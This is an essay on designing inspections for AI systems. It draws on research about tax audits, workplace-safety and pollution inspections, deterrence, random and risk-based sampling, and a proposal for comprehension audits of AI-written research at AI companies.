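Neither audits nor letters had any effect on income that someone else, such as an employer, had already reported to the authority, because there was almost nothing to correct. People evaded tax on about 0.3 per cent of this income, compared with 37 per cent of the income they reported themselves, according to another version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*. An employer's report lets the authority catch a false return without an audit, so the chance of getting caught is close to 1. An AI authority could get some of the same benefit from records that the operator does not control. If the hiring tool's supplier reported how many applicants each customer had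 screened, the hospital could hardly deny using the tool.

Norway's environmental regulator sent a similar letter to companies, with no sign that it reduced violations. In 2007 the regulator began enforcing previously neglected rules on hazardous substances in imported goods, such as toys and electronics. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) reports an experiment in which the regulator, with Telle's help, assigned its checks at random among about 2,000 importers. Some importers also got a letter explaining their legal duties and announcing that the regulator would audit more firms. Auditors then found violations at 41 per cent of the firms that had received the letter and 33 per cent of those that had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

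Actual audits had a much clearer effect. Auditors found violations at 26 per cent of firms audited the year before and at 41 per cent of firms that had not been. The improvement was greater after an official's visit (28 percentage points) than after a "self-audit" (12 points), in which the firm filled in the form itself.

Telle suggests that warnings may explain why audits worked and the letter did not. The regulator normally gave violators a chance to comply before imposing any penalty. F was therefore close to zero for a first offence, so raising p made little difference to p × F. A firm that has not been warned can wait until the regulator catches it and then comply, and may be better off not learning the rules until then. After a warning, its next breach could be expensive.

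The letters also differed in how strongly they threatened an audit. The Danish letter gave each person a specific chance of being audited, which was at least 50 per cent. The Norwegian letter gave no figure. The regulator went on to audit only about 9 per cent of the importers each year, mostly by self-audit, so those who ignored the letter may have judged the risk correctly.

### Whether the inspector finds the breach

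Inspections don't deter firms that expect them to miss violations. Norway's experiment offers rare evidence of how much the inspection method matters, because the regulator randomly assigned firms to a visit or a self-audit using the same forms. Officials found violations at 54 per cent of the firms they visited, while self-audits revealed them at only 30 per cent. This suggests that self-audits missed nearly half of the violators, or more if the visits also missed some. Some firms may have lied, and others may not have understood the rules well enough to recognise a violation.

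The number of violations reported also depends on the inspector. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27 per cent more violations than returning inspectors. Jin and Lee ruled out two explanations, that returning inspectors had grown too friendly with the owners and that the agency sent new inspectors to worse restaurants.

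Jin and Lee were left with two explanations for why new inspectors report more violations. One is that restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and concentrate on that, so a new inspector with other priorities finds what the restaurant has neglected. The other is that inspectors pay more attention on their first visit. After adjusting for differences in what inspectors look for, Jin and Lee still found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit.

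If new inspectors raised the city agency's detection rate by 15 per cent, from 20 to 23 per cent of breaches, the penalty needed to deter the hospital would fall from $2.5 million to about $2.2 million. Rotating inspectors may be harder for AI than for restaurants, because each new inspector at the hospital would need three weeks to learn how its tool stores records. One compromise is to keep an experienced inspector on each case and add a new colleague who chooses some of the tests. Familiarity is an extreme problem for the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, because the companies see them every week and can learn what they tend to check.

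New York City's enforcement of its hiring-tool law shows how far poor detection can weaken deterrence. If the potential problems that state auditors found were all real breaches, the city's reviewers had detected at most one in 17. At that detection rate, and with a 10 per cent chance of a review, an employer that saved $50,000 a year by breaking the law would need to face a penalty of about $8.5 million to be deterred.

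### Do the same incentives apply to AI operators?

These experiments involved employers, importers and taxpayers, so applying their results to AI requires judgement. The deterrence model assumes that operators know the rules, think an inspection is reasonably likely, and face a penalty that matters to them. Each assumption is doubtful for at least some AI operators.

A large AI developer has lawyers who follow the rules closely, but a hospital that buys a hiring tool may not know that any rules apply. Whether New York's law applies depends on how much weight recruiters give the tool's score, which the hospital may never have measured. An inspector could help just by explaining the law. Levine's testimony lists information from the inspector as one possible reason California's workplaces became safer. But the Norwegian letter also explained the law and had no detectable effect, so sending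 out guidance may not be enough.

Deterrence is weaker when harm is hidden, because the operator may not know that it is breaking a rule. A hospital whose tool might reject more women, for example, has to decide whether to spend money checking. A large fine will encourage it to check only if ignorance is no defence. If the hospital can expect a warning for a bias it didn't know about, but a fine for one it had found and left in place, it may prefer not to look. Lawmakers can avoid this by making the check compulsory, as New York does with its annual bias audit.

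AI companies probably differ widely in how much they expect to be inspected. After the AI Office's August letters, the leading developers have good reason to expect its attention. It is less certain that the office's small staff would notice a false or incomplete answer. The hospital has little reason to expect any inspection. The main European rules for its tool do not apply yet, and New York has had very few complaints to act on.

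The city agency could raise operators' expectations of being inspected more cheaply by copying the Danish letters. It could tell 100 operators in writing that each has a 50 per cent chance of an inspection this year, and then inspect 50. It would have to carry out those inspections, because operators talk to each other and would soon learn if the threat was empty.

Even a large penalty may not deter violations if the chance of getting caught is low. New York's maximum of $1,500 per day comes to $547,500 for a single violation that lasts all year. With a 2 per cent chance of getting caught, the expected cost is about $11,000, which would not deter an employer that saved $50,000 by not complying. The EU's maximum fine for a model provider with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, so the expected cost at the same 2 per cent chance is €6 million a year. Few authorities start with the maximum,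 however. The power to take a model off the market may worry a developer more than any fine, because the developer would lose revenue every day until it fixed the problem.

Warnings are a particularly weak deterrent for software providers. A factory owner who waits for a warning may have to buy new equipment in a hurry, but the chatbot's provider can often correct a fault for all forty housing associations in a single update, so it loses little by waiting for an inspector to find the fault. The agency could still give warnings for honest mistakes, while fining providers that skipped a required test or ignored earlier reports of the same fault.

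Public bodies are harder to deter with fines. If a city fines its own benefits office over a fraud-scoring model, the money moves from one public budget to another, and the officials who chose the model may lose nothing. An order to suspend the model, or a published report naming the department responsible, would probably matter more to them.

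## Random selection

Inspections based on complaints or risk rankings are a poor way to estimate how many of the city's 1,000 systems break the rules, because the inspected systems differ from the rest. In the earlier example, inspectors found breaches in 60 of the 100 top-ranked systems. The citywide rate could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if all the other systems comply, to 96 per cent, if none of them do. Inspections that follow complaints leave the citywide rate similarly uncertain.

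In a random draw, a system's faults have no influence on whether the agency picks it. Any single draw of 100 systems may contain too many violators or too few, but the average over all possible draws equals the true rate. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The agency can also work out how far one draw is likely to stray. If a share p of systems is in breach and the agency draws n of them from a large population, about 95 per cent of draws will give a result within

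1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

of the truth. With 20 per cent in breach and 100 draws, that is about 8 percentage points. (For the city it is about 7, as in the earlier example, because 100 draws cover a tenth of its systems.) A national authority with 100,000 systems would also get within 8 points from 100 inspections, since precision depends much more on the number inspected than on the share. Halving the margin takes about four times as many inspections.

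A simple draw also gives every operator the same chance of an inspection, so the hospital cannot lower its chance by having applicants who never complain or by looking safe on paper. The draw protects against favouritism as well. Inspectors who pick their own targets may spare operators they know, and other operators may suspect this even when it is untrue. The Dutch education minister turned to random checks for a similar reason, after staff at the student grants agency had picked students with foreign-sounding surnames to investigate. A draw loses this protection if inspectors can swap a system they have drawn for a more convenient one.

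### Random tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has long used random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. Its older programme made taxpayers document every item on their returns. Many found this burdensome, and opposition in Congress led the IRS to adopt a different method, the National Research Program, in 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023).

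The IRS programme's first sample, for the 2001 tax year, had about 45,000 returns. *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that later samples had 12,500 to 14,200 returns a year until 2015. Since then the IRS has usually drawn 4,000 or fewer, because it has had less money and fewer examiners.

From these audits and other data, the IRS estimated that people and businesses paid about 85 per cent of the tax they owed for 2014 to 2016 voluntarily and on time. The audits also showed that about 65 per cent of people who ran unincorporated businesses understated their business income, by an average of $13,500, while another 7.5 per cent overstated it, by about $3,500. An authority that audited only suspicious returns would have been unlikely to find the people who paid too much.

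Such estimates go out of date. The IRS put the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time, at $696 billion for 2022. Johnson points out in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that this projection adjusts the results of audits from 2014 to 2016. An update due in autumn 2025 had not appeared by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. A ten-year-old sample of plumbers' tax returns may still be useful, but AI providers can replace a model overnight, so even a two-year-old sample could describe systems that no longer exist.

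### How many draws it takes to find a fault

Sometimes an agency does not need to know how common a fault is, only whether it occurs at all. If a share p of systems has the fault, each draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be confident to degree C of finding at least one faulty system, the agency needs that probability to be no more than 1 − C. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

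n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to the next whole number. For 95 per cent confidence and a fault in 5 per cent of systems, this is ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or 59 draws.

| Share of systems with the fault | Draws needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

The agency can also use the formula in reverse. If it inspects n randomly selected systems and finds no faults, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. After 100 clean inspections, the rate is probably below 3 per cent.

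Plant-health inspectors use the same mathematics to check shipments for pests. In a worked example from NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, a sample of 20 items from a shipment of 1,000 would detect an infestation rate of 14 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The 3/n rule gives 15 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes. NAPPO warns that sampling can never prove that a pest is absent. Similarly, the city could still have as many as 30 faulty systems after 100 clean inspections.

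The basic formula overstates the number of draws for a small population. Each time inspectors examine a sound system, they remove it from the pool, so the next draw is a little more likely to hit a faulty one. If D of N systems have the fault, a good approximation is

n ≈ [1 − (1 − C)^(1/D)] × [N − (D − 1)/2].

For the city's 1,000 systems, this correction makes little difference at a 5 per cent fault rate, where the number of inspections falls from 59 to 57. At 1 per cent it falls from 299 to 258. The correction matters most for small groups, such as the forty housing associations that use the same chatbot. If nobody reads tenants' conversations at two of them (5 per cent), the basic formula gives 59 inspections, which is more than the number of associations, while the corrected one gives 31. That is still most of them, so the agency might as well inspect all forty. The IPPC's *Methodologies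 for sampling of consignments* (2008), an international standard for plant inspectors, has an appendix of sample sizes for small shipments.

### When inspectors miss faults

These numbers are correct only if an inspection always reveals the fault, which would be an optimistic assumption for AI. IPPC's *A Practical Manual of Methodologies for Sampling of Consignments*, a training document for plant inspectors, makes the same assumption by setting the "efficacy of detection" at 100 per cent.

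If inspectors find only a share d of the faults, the agency must replace p with p × d in the formula. If 5 per cent of systems have a fault and inspectors notice it one time in five, each draw has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a fault, and the agency needs 299 draws instead of 59. Clean results are also weaker evidence, because the upper limit on the true fault rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). After 100 clean inspections by these inspectors, the true rate could still be as high as 15 per cent.

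Missed faults also distort estimates. If inspectors have a probability d = 0.2 of finding a breach that exists, and they find one in 4 of 100 systems, the best estimate is that 4/0.2, or 20, of the 100 were in breach. But dividing by 0.2 also multiplies the margin of error by five, to almost 20 percentage points. The agency must also know d, which is hard to measure.

IRS examiners miss some of the underreported tax in the returns they audit. To correct for this, the IRS compares the results of different examiners and estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found in each audit. The adjustment raises its estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so nearly half of the total comes from errors that no examiner recorded. GAO found that the IRS had not investigated why its examiners missed so much.

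The method also can't account for anything that every examiner overlooks. In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed the returns of people with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different issues from the regular examiners. If the regular examiners never detect those issues, the adjustment leaves them out. According to GAO, the IRS reported in July 2025 that it was working with outsiders on a new method.

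IRS officials said they could not check the adjustment in the field because they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. An AI agency may find this easier, because it could give a second team the logs and archived model from a random tenth of its inspections without revealing what the first team found. If the second team finds ten breaches and the first team caught four of them, d is probably around 40 per cent. It may well be lower, since both teams could have missed the same breaches.

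### Drawing from separate groups

A simple draw of 100 systems may include few of the ones that matter most. If 100 of the city's 1,000 systems make high-stakes decisions about jobs or benefits, the draw would include about ten of them, too few to say much about them. To avoid this, the agency can use stratified sampling, in which it divides the population into groups (strata) and makes a separate random draw from each.

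It might draw 50 systems from each group, and find 15 breaches among the high-stakes systems and 5 among the others. That is 20 breaches in 100 inspections, but 20 per cent would be the wrong estimate for the city, because the draw over-represents high-stakes systems. The agency has to weight each group by its share of the population:

0.1 × 30 per cent + 0.9 × 10 per cent = 12 per cent.

The margin of error for high-stakes systems is then about 9 percentage points, compared with about 27 if the agency had inspected only ten of them. But the margin for the city as a whole is slightly wider, about 7 points instead of 6.

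The IRS has sampled in this way from the start. Its first sample included extra high-income returns so that researchers could draw valid conclusions about smaller groups, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*. When an authority cuts the sample, estimates for small groups lose the most precision. The programme used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed a tax credit for low earners. Since the redesign it has included fewer than 500, which more than doubles the margin of error for that group.

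### A list to draw from

An agency can draw at random only from the systems on its list. If operators of noncompliant systems are less likely to register them, even a perfectly random draw will underestimate the violation rate.

Lists of AI systems are hard to keep complete, even inside one organisation. The IRS's inventory of its own AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025 (GAO, 2026). Of those, 65 were too sensitive to report publicly or were research projects exempt from reporting, so a random sample drawn from the public list would have missed more than half. The auditors also found the full inventory incomplete (Collins, 2026, *GAO Report Reveals Gaps in IRS AI Workforce Planning, Inventory Management*). New York City has no public register of the hiring tools its law covers, which is a large part of why nobody knows how many employers are breaking that law.

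An agency without a register of AI systems could use a list of organisations instead, since every city has records of its hospitals, landlords and large employers. Inspectors could draw 50 organisations at random, search each one's purchase records for AI, and inspect what they find. This would also reveal how many systems their operators had failed to declare. However, systems in the same hospital tend to share managers and weaknesses, so ten systems from one hospital provide less information about the city's systems than ten from different hospitals.

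The agency also has to decide what counts as one system. If the housing chatbot is on the register forty times, a draw of 100 from 1,000 entries will almost certainly include it at least once, while a tool with a single customer has a 10 per cent chance. Repeated entries are reasonable for estimating how many organisations have a faulty system, but to estimate how many products are faulty, the agency should list the chatbot once.

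Inspectors need the same care when they sample within a system, for instance when they read a few hundred of the chatbot's conversations. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, discuss this problem for the yearly audits of large online platforms in the EU, where auditors must justify their sample size and technique. They distinguish random samples from convenience samples, which contain whatever is easiest to obtain. They point out that a sample of posts taken after moderation leaves out everything the platform has already removed. Such a sample shows what users see, but not how much illegal material people tried to post. An inspector who wants to know how often the chatbot produces a dangerous answer should find out whether the logs include answers that a safety filter blocked.

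### Comprehension audits of AI-written research

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes applying the detection formula inside AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code, and human reviewers may not understand what they approve. Independent auditors would select pieces of research and question the people responsible for them, as in an oral examination, without allowing them to use AI to answer. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they could show that they understand it.

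The number of audits depends on how common failures are and how sure the company wants to be of finding one:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50 per cent chance | For 90 per cent | For 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10 per cent | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25 per cent | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues consider a modest audit budget sufficient because the main danger they have in mind is a widespread loss of understanding. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits per quarter would almost certainly find a failure and trigger closer scrutiny. This calculation assumes random selection and independent failures. If five of the 17 pieces come from one overstretched team, those five will tend to pass or fail together, and the audits will provide less evidence than 17 independent ones.

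When failures are rarer, the proposal relies more on risk cues, such as fewer comments from human reviewers on new code. Auditors would therefore choose some work based on these cues and some at random, either across the whole organisation or within each part of it. They could drop a cue-based audit if early evidence suggested that people understood the work, but they would have to complete every random audit. The periodic reports would give separate results for the two kinds of audit. Otherwise, a company's failure rate could appear to double just because its auditors had become better at spotting suspicious work.

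The IRS has similarly split its research audits. For the 2021 tax year, it drew 1,500 returns at random from groups covering the whole population and chose another 2,500 because its models predicted a large correction.

No company has yet tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22, which would have a 90 per cent chance of finding a failure if 10 per cent of the work would fail. They expect the pilot to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours per audit. At that rate, the 90 audits needed to be nearly certain of finding a failure at a 5 per cent failure rate would take about 4,000 hours.

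A pilot with no failures would be only mildly reassuring. By the 3/n rule, 22 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, even if the auditors never miss a gap in someone's understanding. The proposal acknowledges that finding no problems could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audits miss cases where they don't. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately before comparing notes. This would show how consistent they are, but they could agree and both be wrong.

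### The cost of inspecting the compliant

The main objection to random inspections is that they use inspectors' limited time on operators who have done nothing wrong. In the city, about 80 of 100 randomly drawn systems would comply. Their operators would lose several days to the inspection, and the inspectors could have spent the time on systems with obvious problems.

In tax audits, random selection can recover much less money than targeting. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS and used its random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate an authority that could choose only 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000. Random selection recovered $12.7 million in unpaid tax over the whole period, while choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million. Under random selection,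 53 per cent of audits led to little or no extra tax, compared with 36.5 per cent under targeting. Henderson and colleagues note that taxpayers may see an audit that finds nothing as unfair, and cite evidence that such an audit can make people less compliant afterwards.

Random inspections that find no breach still help the agency estimate what share of systems is in breach, because it has to count the systems that comply as well. They would be hard to justify if the only aim were to collect tax. When the simulated tax authority audited only the most suspicious returns and used a model to fill in the rest, its estimate of the average underpayment was off by 16 per cent on average. The error fell to 6 per cent when it chose a tenth of its audits at random.

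An authority can also inspect fewer compliant operators without giving up an unbiased estimate. It can favour risky systems in the draw, as long as every system keeps some chance of selection and the authority knows what that chance is. It then weights each result by one divided by the chance. Suppose the city agency rates 200 systems as high-risk and draws 80 of them, but draws only 20 of the other 800. Each high-risk system in the draw stands for 2.5 systems, and each of the others stands for 40. If inspectors find 36 breaches in the first group and 2 in the second, the estimate for the city is

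36 × 2.5 + 2 × 40 = 170 breaches, or 17 per cent.

The weakness of this method is that the estimate depends heavily on a few inspections. If the inspectors had drawn one more faulty system from the low-risk group, the estimate would have risen from 17 to 21 per cent.

Henderson and colleagues tested a more elaborate version that sorts tax returns into groups by predicted underpayment, picks the riskier groups more often, and then draws at random within each group. This recovered $41.5 million, nearly as much as pure targeting, and its estimates had an average error of only 0.4 per cent. But individual estimates varied about twice as much as those from a fully random sample, enough that a single estimate would typically have been further from the truth than the biased one from pure targeting.

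The unbiased method is still the better choice for an authority that can wait. Its errors tend to cancel out over several years and shrink as the sample grows. The bias from targeting may persist, and the authority cannot measure it without a random sample for comparison. An authority that needs a usable figure after one year should draw more of its sample from the low-risk group and accept that it will find fewer breaches.

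Random audits also improve targeting. The IRS scores tax returns with a formula that it trains on random audits rather than ordinary ones, which cover only returns that already looked suspicious. Government Executive (2026) reports that as staff cuts reduce the number of audits, the IRS will have less data to train new AI models or adjust existing ones.

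## Selection by predicted risk

"Risk" can mean a system's chance of breaking a rule, the harm it is likely to do, or the harm that an inspection would prevent, and the city agency could rank its 1,000 systems by any of the three.

Let v be the chance that a system is in breach, H the harm that a breach would do in a year, and e the share of that harm that an inspection would prevent. The share e is low if inspectors are likely to miss the breach, if the operator is unlikely to fix it, or if the harm would soon stop anyway. The three measures are then v, v × H and v × H × e. Here they are for three of the city's systems, with invented figures:

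| System | Chance of breach (v) | Yearly harm if in breach (H) | Share an inspection prevents (e) | Expected harm (v × H) | Harm averted (v × H × e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing chatbot | 60 per cent | $50,000 | 90 per cent | $30,000 | $27,000 |
| Hospital's hiring tool | 30 per cent | $300,000 | 50 per cent | $90,000 | $45,000 |
| Fraud-scoring model | 10 per cent | $2 million | 5 per cent | $200,000 | $10,000 |

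The chatbot has the highest chance of a breach, the fraud-scoring model has the highest expected harm, and inspecting the hiring tool would avert the most harm. Inspecting the fraud-scoring model would avert the least harm because the benefits office is about to replace it.

If inspections all cost the same, an agency that wants to reduce harm should rank systems by how much harm inspecting each one would avert. This is the hardest of the three measures to estimate, because nobody sees what would have happened without the inspection. The chance of a breach is the easiest to estimate, and it is also politically attractive because a high rate of detected breaches looks like success. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a blog post, suggests that regulators under pressure have an incentive to pursue provable violators.

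### Testing targeting rules on workplace injuries

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared several ways of choosing workplaces for inspection. They used the lottery from OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme. To compile the lottery lists, OSHA collected injury figures each year from 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries.

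On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. The researchers valued the avoided injuries at about $125,000, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

This is more than twice the 4 per cent that Arnold Ventures reported, mainly because it adjusts for later inspections of workplaces that the lottery did not pick. Johnson and colleagues report that, by the fourth year after the draw, inspectors had visited 78 per cent of the workplaces picked and 28 per cent of the others. Because the inspection rates differed by only 50 percentage points, the effect of an actual inspection should be about double the gap in injuries between the two groups. That gap was just under 4 per cent, which suggests an effect of nearly 8 per cent. The adjustment is reasonable, but the 4 per cent figure deserves some weight because the researchers had fixed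 that analysis in advance.

A separate official evaluation was inconclusive. In *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016) used an experiment with 2,520 workplaces and a comparison of workplaces near OSHA's cutoffs. They found no statistically significant effect of inspections, but could not rule out reductions in injury rates of up to about 40 per cent.

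OSHA had chosen its lists by the injury rate two years earlier. Johnson and colleagues estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have averted under three other rules:

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries averted, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the past four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times as many |
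| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

The last rule would have prevented up to 16,000 more injuries over the decade, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, an article by the same researchers in The Regulatory Review.

The lottery made this comparison possible because it left similar workplaces with and without an inspection. The researchers randomly split the roughly 16,000 lottery entries in half and used one half to train two models. They trained the first on workplaces that OSHA had not picked, to predict how many injuries a workplace would have without an inspection. They used the second, a causal forest, to find the kinds of workplace where the gap in injuries between picked and unpicked entries was largest.

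The researchers then used the models to identify the workplaces in the other half that each rule would have chosen. Suppose a rule would have chosen 1,000 workplaces, of which the lottery had picked 400. If those 400 averaged 4 serious injuries a year and the other 600 averaged 4.5, being picked prevented an average of half a serious injury a year at the kind of workplace this rule selects. They repeated this with 250 different splits so that the result would not depend on a single split.

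Most of the improvement required no machine learning. A single year's injury rate is noisy, so a workplace with one freak accident can top the list even if it has little to correct. Using four years of records reduces this noise. Size probably matters too, because OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, while the new rules count total injuries. If inspections cut injuries by a tenth everywhere, inspecting a warehouse with 12 injuries among 100 workers would prevent about one, while inspecting a factory with 80 injuries among 1,000 workers would prevent eight, despite the factory's lower rate. Conversable Economist points out that a regulator might prefer a simple rule it can explain to a slightly better one it cannot.

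Targeting predicted injuries also worked about as well as targeting the predicted effect of an inspection. This may be because inspections reduce injuries by a similar percentage in most workplaces, so the largest reductions come where there are the most injuries. Inspections of AI systems are less likely to have such uniform effects, because one provider may correct a fault in an afternoon while another may be unable to correct it at all.

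These estimates come from past data, and a new rule might change how uninspected workplaces behave. Johnson and colleagues tested for such an effect by comparing workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put a workplace on OSHA's main list. Being above the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by 31 percentage points, but among workplaces that were not inspected, those above it had no fewer injuries afterwards than those below. OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so managers may not have known that they were more likely to be inspected. An agency that publishes its targeting rule could get a different result.

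### What inspectors in Gujarat knew

Authorities can predict risk with a computer model or with an experienced inspector's judgement. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of removing that judgement.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the state's pollution regulator, which had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as its rules required. A project summary of the same title from J-PAL, a research centre on poverty, describes the design. Of 960 heavily polluting plants, the researchers randomly assigned 481 to extra inspections and left 479 for comparison. Each plant in the first group was due an inspection in the first quarter and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each of the next three quarters. The regulator could not redirect these visits to plants it considered worse.

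The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance barely improved. Without extra inspections, about 61 per cent of the researchers' pollution readings were within the legal limit. Extra inspections raised that share by less than 4 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 12.

Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits the regulator chose itself. Officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from plants in the experiment, so they are unlikely to have treated those plants more leniently. The extra visits probably achieved little because so many were to plants with little to correct.

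Duflo and colleagues modeled how plants respond to inspections and penalties. In their model, half the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Simulations suggested that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution by three times as much as the same number of random ones. This ratio depends on the model's assumptions, including that the regulator chooses plants to cut pollution as much as possible.

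The regulator also knew things that were not in its files. At the end of the experiment, the researchers measured each plant's pollution and kept the results from the regulator. Over the following year, the regulator visited plants in the comparison group more often if they had worse readings. Plants at more than five times the legal limit got about 0.7 more inspections than similar plants that complied, compared with an average of 1.4 inspections per plant. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's own recent measurements did not explain the pattern, but inspectors may have seen the smoke or heard from neighbours.

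Even so, the regulator's information was poor. In the year before the experiment, it had pollution readings for only about two-fifths of the plants. Gujarat also required some plants to hire outside auditors, but EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, describes that system as corrupt. When its researchers secretly checked plants after the auditors had left, they found 59 per cent in violation. According to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, the regulator changed the rules in 2015 so that auditors are assigned to plants at random and paid from a central pool or at fixed fees, and independent staff check some of their reports. New York's hiring law has a weakness similar to that of Gujarat's old system, because employers hire their own bias auditors, and an agency that ranked employers by their published audits would be relying on evidence the employers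 had paid for.

In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, a regulator that could observe only 15 per cent of the variation in pollution did best by concentrating its inspections on the few plants that looked worst, because only an extreme signal meant much. When it could observe 60 per cent, it could also trust moderately bad signals, so it did better to include more plants, some of which could clean up cheaply. But the simulated regulator gains nothing from learning about plants it rarely visits. A new AI authority has much to learn, which is a reason to spread its inspections more widely than these results suggest.

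### Learning only from the inspected

OSHA had injury reports from workplaces whether or not an inspector had visited them, an advantage most authorities lack. The city agency would know about breaches only in systems it had inspected, many of which it would have picked because they looked suspicious.

Suppose an agency has inspected chatbots only after complaints, and half of them were in breach. A model trained on these cases will rate chatbots as very risky, even if only 5 per cent of those without complaints break a rule. The agency needs some random inspections to correct this error, just as the IRS uses random audits to correct its scoring formula. The agency could also ask every operator for a few routine figures, such as how many decisions people appealed and how many appeals succeeded.

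Operators can manipulate the figures they report themselves. Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many firms that comply fully despite high injury rates, and misses firms that under-report injuries or whose dangerous conditions have not yet badly hurt anyone. An AI authority that ranked operators by reported incidents would have the same problem, and the operators that looked hardest for incidents would rank worst.

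As precautions, OSHA audited a random sample of the injury reports, imposed large fines for false ones, and added some workplaces to its target list because they had reported very low injury rates or had not replied. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that employers were keeping their reported rates just below the cutoff, but this would have been difficult because OSHA usually changed the cutoff each year and applied it to two-year-old figures. The city agency could likewise inspect a few operators that report no appeals or errors.

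### Predictions that confirm themselves

A ranking can also create the evidence that seems to support it. Suppose 500 of the city's systems belong to landlords and 500 to employers, and 20 per cent of each group are in breach. In its first year, the agency happens to inspect 60 of the landlords' systems and 40 of the employers'. It should find about 12 breaches among the landlords and 8 among the employers.

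If the inspectorate divides the next year's inspections in proportion to the breaches it found, it will again inspect 60 landlords and 40 employers and find more breaches among landlords. If it instead sends every inspector to the group with more breaches, it will find about 20 among landlords and none among employers. It will then have recorded about 32 breaches by landlords and 8 by employers over two years, although the two groups are equally compliant.

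Counting breaches per inspection solves this version of the problem, since the rate is 20 per cent for both groups, but it does not protect against bad luck in a small sample. If the agency inspects only five systems used by employers, there is about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) that all five will comply. If the agency then decides that employers are safe and stops inspecting them, it will never discover its error. The opposite mistake tends to be corrected, because the agency keeps inspecting the group it wrongly suspects and finds that most of the systems comply. Over time, the remaining errors are therefore mostly about systems the agency wrongly thinks are safe.

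The remedy is to keep inspecting some systems in every group, chosen at random, however safe the group looks.

Inspectors' expectations can have a similar effect. An inspector who knows a system has a high risk score may search for an extra day and find a breach that would have gone unnoticed in a system with a lower score. The agency could withhold the score from inspectors in a sample of cases and compare their findings with those of inspectors who saw it.

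### Unequal burdens in US tax audits

Rankings can also place a much heavier burden on one group than another. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The estimate is a range because neither the IRS nor the researchers had data on individuals' race. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, says in the Stanford HAI article *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* that IRS staff are unlikely to have intended the disparity. The team attributes it to the agency's secret selection algorithms.

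Much of the gap arises among people who claim the earned income tax credit, which supplements low wages. The IRS had chosen to prioritise wrongly claimed credits over other errors. These cases appeal to an agency with few staff. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that 32 per cent of the credit's payments in 2022 were improper, many because of honest mistakes, and that the average audit takes five hours.

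The disparity depends partly on how the IRS defines risk. In an earlier version of the study, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different rules for selecting returns. Selecting returns to find the most unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, but minimising the share of audits that find nothing tended to raise those rates.

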